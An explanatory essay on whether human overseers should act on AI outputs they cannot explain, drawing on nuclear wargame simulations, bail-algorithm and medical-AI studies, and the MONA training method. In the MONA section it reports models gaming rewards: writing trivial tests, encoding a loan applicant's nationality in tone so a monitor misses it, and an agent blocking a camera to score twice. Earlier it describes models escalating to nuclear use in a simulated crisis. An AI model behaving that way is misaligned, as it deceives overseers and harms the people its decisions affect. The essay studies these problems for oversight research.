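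The instructions and scoring may also have produced the behaviour. In one scenario, Payne told the models that whoever struck first would probably survive, that whoever hesitated faced annihilation, and that success required "decisive nuclear action". In another, backing down would make allies desert. The scoring also gave much less weight to a threat to destroy the enemy's cities until one side had used a nuclear weapon, so using one made later threats more effective. Models that follow instructions and learn from the results of earlier turns would probably escalate in such a game, whatever they might do elsewhere.

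Payne replies that the same instructions led to very different behaviour. Claude opened the first-strike scenario against Gemini by proposing that all forces return to their starting positions, on the grounds that the intelligence was unreliable, and it still won. When GPT-5.2 played itself in the alliance scenario, the game lasted 40 turns and neither side went beyond nuclear signalling. Each model also played both countries. So the set-up did not determine every choice, but it could still have pushed all three models towards escalation.

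An earlier study, *Human vs. Machine* (2024) by Lamparth and colleagues, compared language models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. According to Payne, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts, and the wording of the scenario strongly affected the models. The difference makes it less likely that the game's rules alone explain such escalation, though the effect of wording suggests that the rules still matter a great deal. Neither result shows that the experts' choices were right, since they were playing a game too.

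The best reading of Payne's results is that many of the escalations were sound given the simulation's objective but would be errors for any government that wants its people to survive. It is harder to tell how much we can learn about the models from them, because Payne did not vary the rules separately from the scenarios. For example, the games with deadlines also included the scenarios about a first strike and the destruction of the regime, so those scenarios, rather than the deadline, may have changed GPT-5.2's behaviour.

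More informative experiments would change one thing at a time:

- Play the same scenario with and without a deadline.
- Subtract points for civilian deaths, and tell the models so.
- Let both sides win something from a negotiated settlement.
- Have national security experts play under identical rules.

If the models stopped using nuclear weapons once the scoring counted deaths, the scoring would explain most of what they did. If they continued, there would be a much stronger case that they reason badly about war. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) goes partway toward such a test by including scenarios on arms control and non-proliferation as well as escalation. Developers have replaced the three models Payne tested with newer ones, so learning how current systems behave requires running the games again.

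### What nobody can test

Some disputes remain open even when everyone agrees on the objective, because the decision happens only once. If an adviser gives a peace offer a 70% chance of success and it fails, nobody can repeat the offer many times in the same crisis to see whether the forecast was right. An overseer can check whether events the adviser rated at 70% happen about 70% of the time, but this tests the adviser's general judgement rather than that one forecast.

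The rarest events leave very few historical cases to check an AI system's judgment against. Payne points out that nuclear weapons have existed for only about 80 years, and no great power has used one in a crisis with another. He suggests that the norm against using them may be more fragile than it looks, because we have only seen crises that ended without nuclear use. If the chance of such use were 1% a year, the chance of getting through 80 years without it would still be 45%. At 3.7% a year, it would be 5%. The historical record therefore can't show whether a system is mistaken when it considers the risk small or large.

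Other results arrive too late to guide the decision. A reform of schools or pensions may take 30 years to show its full effect, and by then many other things will have changed. Officials can measure early signs, such as exam results, but these may mislead them, just as a treatment can improve a patient's blood pressure without saving the patient's life. They also have to decide how much the distant future counts. Suppose a plan costs 50 million now and returns 100 million in 30 years. At a discount rate of 1% a year, the return is worth about 74 million today and the plan is good. At 3% it is worth about 41 million and the plan is bad. The choice of rate depends partly on a forecast of how rich people will be and partly on a judgement about what people today owe to future generations.

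People's goals can also change once they see the outcome. Suppose the delivery company weighted profit at 0.5, fairness at 0.3 and speed at 0.2, and chose the odd plan because it scored 6.9 against 6.1. The profits arrive as predicted, but elderly villagers write to complain that they can no longer get their shopping. The managers change the weights to 0.3, 0.5 and 0.2, and the expected plan now wins by 6.3 to 5.9. The system made no error by the objective it was given. The managers are not necessarily being inconsistent either, because they may have learned from the letters how much fairness matters to them, though they may also just be embarrassed by the complaints. If they wrote down their weights and reasons before choosing, they can see that their values changed and avoid blaming the forecast, but they can't determine by experiment whether the old weights or the new ones were right.

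## Whether to act on an output nobody can yet explain

An overseer sometimes has to decide whether to act on a system's output before anyone can explain it or finish testing it. How much freedom overseers should have to overrule the system depends on how well people choose when to do so.

### Judges who overruled an algorithm

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies bail judges in a large city in the eastern United States, who decide whether defendants go home or stay in jail before trial. By law, they should release most defendants while keeping misconduct low, meaning missed court dates and new arrests. An algorithm adds up points for factors such as age and criminal record, then recommends release or detention. The 62 judges handled 37,855 cases between 2016 and 2020. They overruled 12% of the recommendations to release and 54% of the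 recommendations to detain, or 18% overall.

A strict judge sees less misconduct than a lenient one simply by releasing fewer people, so Angelova and colleagues compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, for example, they estimated how much misconduct would have followed if the 80% with the lowest risk scores had gone free. Some of those people had stayed in jail, so nobody knew how they would have behaved. But the court assigned cases to judges almost at random, and more lenient judges had released similar defendants, whose behaviour helped the researchers estimate what the jailed defendants would have done.

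By overruling the algorithm, the judges raised misconduct by an average of 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10% did better. Nearly 70% did no better than if they had picked the cases to overrule at random.

The successful judges overruled the algorithm about as often as the rest, and for defendants who looked similar on paper. They also had similar politics and years of experience, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The main difference seems to be how they used information that it lacked. In a survey, they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less successful judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which someone else had committed a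 serious violent offence while on release.

Angelova and colleagues describe this evidence about the judges' reasoning as only suggestive. The algorithm was also a simple points system whose factors the judges knew, so their situation was very different from move 37. Still, the study suggests that a useful question for anyone who wants to overrule a system is what relevant fact they have that the system did not. Someone who can name such a fact deserves more weight than someone who just finds the output odd.

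### When people improve on a system's advice

The judges' results fit a wider pattern. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments that had measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI performed 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39).

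The result depended heavily on whether people or the AI were better at the task. When people were better, the combination beat both by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, adding a person lowered performance by 0.54 standard deviations. One group of researchers found both effects using the same experimental design and equally accurate AI systems.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI advice |
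|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 73% | 81% | 90% |

People made the final decision in more than 95% of the systems that Vaccaro and colleagues examined. The researchers suspect that people who are good at a task are also good at judging when to trust the AI. If so, overseers will be worst at judging when to overrule a system on the tasks it does better than they do. Those are also the tasks where its sound outputs are most likely to baffle them.

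Showing people an explanation, or the AI's confidence in its answer, made no significant difference on average. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, a reanalysis of the same research, offers a possible reason. Explanations were associated with better joint results in experiments that also told people how their decisions had turned out, and with worse results in experiments that did not. Few of the experiments were designed to help people learn, and the reanalysis compares different studies, so feedback may not be the cause. But it is plausible that people cannot learn when to trust an explanation if they never find out whether it was right.

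### Doctors who ignore good advice and follow bad advice

Experts can gain little from using a system that outperforms them. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a randomised trial from 2024 in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Those who could consult a language model had a median score of 76% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with only conventional resources had 74%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

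According to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, a later trial found a modest improvement when doctors received the case information in stages. The paper's own study tested an assistant that made suggestions during spoken consultations and found signs that doctors relied on it too much.

Relying too much on AI advice can do great damage when the advice is wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated how suspicious 50 mammograms looked, with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, but the researchers had made 12 of the next 40 wrong.

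| Radiologists | Correct ratings with a correct suggestion | Correct ratings with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the misleading cases right. The ten correct suggestions at the start were a weak reason to trust the product, because ten successes in a row rule out only error rates above about 26% at 95% confidence. A real product would probably be wrong less often than this simulated one, so the experiment shows how people respond to bad advice, not how much harm such products cause.

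How a system presents its answer can matter as much as the reader's experience. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* compared several formats for a language model's advice to doctors reading medical images. When the model's diagnosis was wrong, doctors followed it 25% to 31% of the time if it was given as a plain answer, about 30% if it came with step-by-step reasoning, and 63% to 80% if it came first in a list of possible diagnoses. Surprisingly, listing alternatives seems to have made doctors less likely to doubt the model's first choice.

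### How likely an output has to be sound

Suppose an output has probability *p* of being sound. Acting on it gains *G* if it is sound and loses *L* if it is not, both compared with what the overseer would otherwise do. Acting is worth it on average if

*pG* − (1 − *p*)*L* > 0,

which means that *p* has to exceed *L*/(*G* + *L*). If the gain is 10 and the loss is 90, the threshold is 90%. If the gain and loss are equal, it is 50%.

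An objection can therefore be decisive even if it is probably wrong. In the earlier example of a system with a 2% error rate, a reviewer's objection raised the chance of an error to 13%. The output was still 87% likely to be sound, but that is below the 90% threshold, so the overseer should not act on it in full. If the stakes were equal, the overseer should go ahead despite the objection.

The person deciding may use a different *G* and *L* from everyone else's, because they may have to answer personally for wrongly overruling a system but can blame the system if they follow it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, compared bail decisions in which judges received an explicit recommendation with similar decisions in which they did not. A recommendation of leniency increased lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in borderline cases. Albright attributes this to recommendations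 changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions.

Public pressure can have a similar effect. In Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow advice to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Misconduct hardly changed, so following the advice more often did not make their decisions noticeably more accurate. An organisation that wants an overseer to apply the threshold honestly should judge the decision on what the overseer knew, and not punish every override that turns out badly.

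### Trying an output at a tenth of the stake

A smaller version of the same gamble has the same threshold. With a gain of 1 and a loss of 9, *p* still has to exceed 90%. A small trial helps because the overseer can learn from it before risking the rest.

Suppose a company with ten warehouses receives a strange plan for arranging its stock. At each warehouse the plan gains 1 if it is sound and loses 9 if it is not. Using it everywhere at once, with an 87% chance that it is sound, would lose 3 on average:

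0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 90 = −3.

The company could instead try the plan in one warehouse, extend it to the other nine if it works and drop it if it fails. If the trial always gives the right answer, a sound plan still gains 10 in total, while a bad one loses only 9. The average result is then

0.87 × 10 − 0.13 × 9 = 7.5,

and the plan is worth trying whenever *p* is above 9/19, or about 47%. A trial that sometimes gives the wrong answer helps less.

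| How the company acts | Plan has to be sound with probability above |
|---|---|
| Uses it everywhere at once | 90% |
| Tries it first, with a trial that passes 90% of sound plans and 20% of bad ones | 73% |
| Tries it first, with a trial that passes 90% of sound plans and 5% of bad ones | 59% |
| Tries it first, with a trial that is never wrong | 47% |

Each bad plan that passes the trial costs the company 90, so a trial that catches more of them may be worth its extra cost. The company could run the trial for longer, or in the warehouse where the plan is most likely to fail.

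This calculation assumes that a tenth of the action risks only a tenth of the loss and that the trial resembles the full change, which isn't always true. Even a limited nuclear strike, meant to test an opponent's response, could start a full nuclear war. A new opening in Diplomacy may do well for a few games and fail once other players have studied it. A trial should also be easy to stop, so the company needs to keep a record of the old arrangement and enough staff to restore it.

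### When waiting is the expensive choice

Doing nothing can be the riskier choice, even though it often feels safe because nobody has approved anything unusual. Suppose a system that manages a power grid recommends cutting off one district immediately, and the engineers see no reason for it. The cut would prevent a regional blackout if the system is right, a gain of 90, and leave a district without power for nothing if it is wrong, a loss of 10. The engineers should then make the cut if they think the system has more than a 10% chance of being right, even if they think it is probably mistaken.

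The engineers may still have time to check first. If they give the system a 30% chance of being right, cutting the power now is worth 0.3 × 90 − 0.7 × 10 = 20 on average. Suppose a ten-minute check would settle the question, but if a blackout is coming, there is a one in five chance it will strike before the check finishes. Checking is then worth 0.3 × 0.8 × 90 = 21.6, slightly more than acting now. If that chance is one in three, checking is worth only 18, so the engineers should cut the power now.

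When delay does no harm, even a perfect check is worth at most the smaller of *pG* and (1 − *p*)*L*. For the warehouse plan this is 8.7, because without the check the company would reject the plan and forgo an 87% chance of gaining 10. For the grid it is 7, the expected loss from an unnecessary cut. An overseer who would have to spend more than that on an investigation should decide without it.

### Training a system to take steps people can approve

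When the possible loss is very large, even the longest realistic track record may not justify acting on an unexplained output. If the loss is 999 times the gain, the output must be more than 99.9% likely to be correct to be worth acting on, and establishing that at 95% confidence would take about 3,000 independent successes without a failure. A developer could instead train the system so that it has no incentive to find strategies its overseer cannot follow. *MONA* ("myopic optimization with non-myopic approval"; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) proposes a method for this.

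In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns to choose the action that leads to the largest total reward, counting rewards that arrive many steps later:

*r*₀ + *γr*₁ + *γ*²*r*₂ + …

Here *r*₀ is the reward for the current step, *r*₁ the reward for the next one, and so on. The discount *γ* is a number up to 1 that can make later rewards count for less. Because later rewards still count, AlphaGo could learn to value a stone for its effect much later in the game. An agent can likewise learn to prepare an exploit now and gain reward from it later, even if every step looks harmless.

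MONA removes the later rewards from the sum. In their place it adds an approval score *A*, which is the overseer's judgement of how useful the action will be in future:

*r*₀ + *A*.

The agent can still learn to carry out long plans, but only because the overseer can understand the purpose of each step. The overseer also has to score each action without seeing how it turned out.

### The three tests of MONA

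Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three simplified settings. In the first two, both methods used the same rewards and differed only in whether a reward for the second step could influence the first.

Gemini 1.5 Flash, a language model, had to write ten tests for a programming problem and then write code that passed them. It earned a reward if the tests were valid and correct, even if they didn't cover the whole problem. For example, when the problem was to determine whether a triangle is isosceles, the model could write ten correct tests that all used isosceles triangles, and a program that always answers "True" would pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught the model to write easy tests like these. It earned high rewards, but its code did badly on separate tests that the researchers had kept back. The model trained with MONA earned lower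 rewards but wrote better code.

The same language model had to rewrite a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accept or reject the loan using only the rewritten version. The researchers had invented the data so that nationality predicted the right answer every time, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the model scored almost perfectly, and a monitor looking for mentions of nationality found almost none. Its rewrites still conveyed nationality through their tone. When two applicants had identical finances, it described the Welsh one favourably and the English one with suspicion. When the researchers swapped the nationalities, its score fell sharply. The model trained with MONA scored about 70%, the best possible without using nationality, and swapping the nationalities made no difference.

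In a small grid world, an agent earned a point for pushing a block into a hole. A camera watched the hole and ended the game after one block. With ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learned to put a block in front of the camera and then score twice. With MONA, it pushed in one block as intended. When the agent could plan further ahead, it blocked the camera more often, although planning ahead also helped when the approval scores were unreliable.

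The approval has to come from a prediction rather than from an observed result. In another version of the loan experiment, the researchers based approval on what happened when a fixed copy of the model made the loan decision. The model again learned to hide the nationality in its tone, because doing so led to better decisions and therefore more approval.

In a later revision of the paper, Farquhar and colleagues report that in one loan experiment they accidentally rewarded the model for mentioning nationality instead of penalising it. Ordinary reinforcement learning still taught the model to hide the information. They suspect that the model already tended to avoid mentioning nationality before this training. If so, a system can learn to conceal its reasons even if nobody punishes it for stating them, so removing a monitor's penalty would not be enough to make its explanations honest. They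 also report an inconclusive auction experiment. They expected ordinary reinforcement learning to teach two bidders to collude, but it never did so stably, so they could not test whether MONA would prevent collusion.

### What an overseer gives up with MONA

Training of this kind gives a system no incentive to learn a good strategy that its overseer would not approve. Farquhar and colleagues accept that MONA would have made AlphaGo's move 37 difficult or impossible, because the experts watching did not see its purpose. KataGo later rated several other moves about as highly, so AlphaGo would have lost little without it. The loss would have been clearer in backgammon, where nearly all experts in the early 1990s preferred slotting to splitting. A program trained on their approval would have learned to slot.

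In a blog post also called *MONA*, Farquhar, Lindner and Shah reply that this trade-off is probably worthwhile for systems far more capable than people. They doubt that people will always be able to tell whether a strategy they don't understand is good or exploits a flaw in the reward. Their argument is much stronger for a system whose reward depends on a human judge's approval than for one that plays Go, where the reward exactly matches the goal of winning. In Go the danger hardly exists, so MONA would give up good moves for no benefit. They did not recommend MONA for the systems of 2025, because developers could still catch and fix most of the exploits those systems found.

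Farquhar and colleagues also argue that the loss is smaller than it first appears, because people can recognise many good plans they could not have produced. The agent can explain its proposal, and the overseer can spend months researching it before giving a score. They prove that, under ideal conditions, MONA does at least as well as copying an expert. Suppose the expert would normally choose an action worth 6 but correctly judges that another action, followed by the expert's usual play, would be worth 7. MONA chooses the better action, while a copy of the expert would still choose the usual one. But MONA will avoid a third action that is worth 9 if followed by moves the expert would never find and 4 otherwise.

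Even a well-run version leaves some problems unsolved. The agent can still cheat within a single step, and in some runs of the coding experiment it wrote a program that just listed the expected answer to each test. It also has an incentive to make each step look good to the overseer, who may then reward persuasive explanations as well as sound actions. An agent may also pursue a harmful plan for reasons that its training did not create.

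*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026), an independent paper that has not been peer reviewed, examines what happens when the approval comes from an imperfect source. Heath first confirmed the original contrast using data the MONA researchers had released, then replaced their ideal approval scores with predictions from simple trained classifiers.

| Training in the block-pushing world | Exploited the camera | Did the task as intended |
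|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning, released data | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval, released data | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with learned approval, Heath's best run | 0.0% | 11.9% |

The last row is only weak evidence that learned approval is safe, because an agent that usually fails at the task has little opportunity to exploit the approval. It is also only weak evidence that learned approval makes an agent useless, because Heath trained for at most about 3,000 steps, compared with around a million in the original, and ran most versions only once. Longer training might have produced a competent agent, or one that exploited the camera.

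Nobody has yet measured how much MONA would reduce an agent's performance on a realistic task. A developer could train two versions of an agent, one with MONA and one without, on a task with a trustworthy final test and compare their results. The difference would show how much performance is lost by keeping the agent's plans ones the overseer can follow.

### A record for each disputed output

An overseer can learn from the decision to follow a strange output, reject it or try it on a small scale if someone writes a short record of the decision before the result is known. The example below uses the delivery company whose system proposed ending evening deliveries to outlying villages.

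| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Objective | Higher profit over the next year, with at least one delivery a week to every village |
| Alternative | Keep the present evening routes |
| Prediction | The system's supporters expect village orders to fall by less than 10%. The objectors expect a fall of more than 30%. |
| Test | End evening deliveries in four of the 40 villages, chosen at random, and compare their orders with those of the other 36 |
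| Date for review | Eight weeks after the change |
| Person responsible | The head of deliveries, who can restore the old routes without asking anyone |

The two predictions should be far enough apart for the test to distinguish them. With four villages, a fall of a few percent could appear by chance, but a real fall of 30% is unlikely to look like one of less than 10%.

Once the company has a few dozen records, it can see whose objections tend to be right and let those people overrule the system more freely. When the stakes are low, it can also try a random sample of the rejected outputs, as with rejected research plans.

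The review date matters most for outputs nobody understands, since their supporters can always say the benefit will come later. If the date arrives and the result is still unclear, the person responsible should either pay for a better test or return to the alternative.
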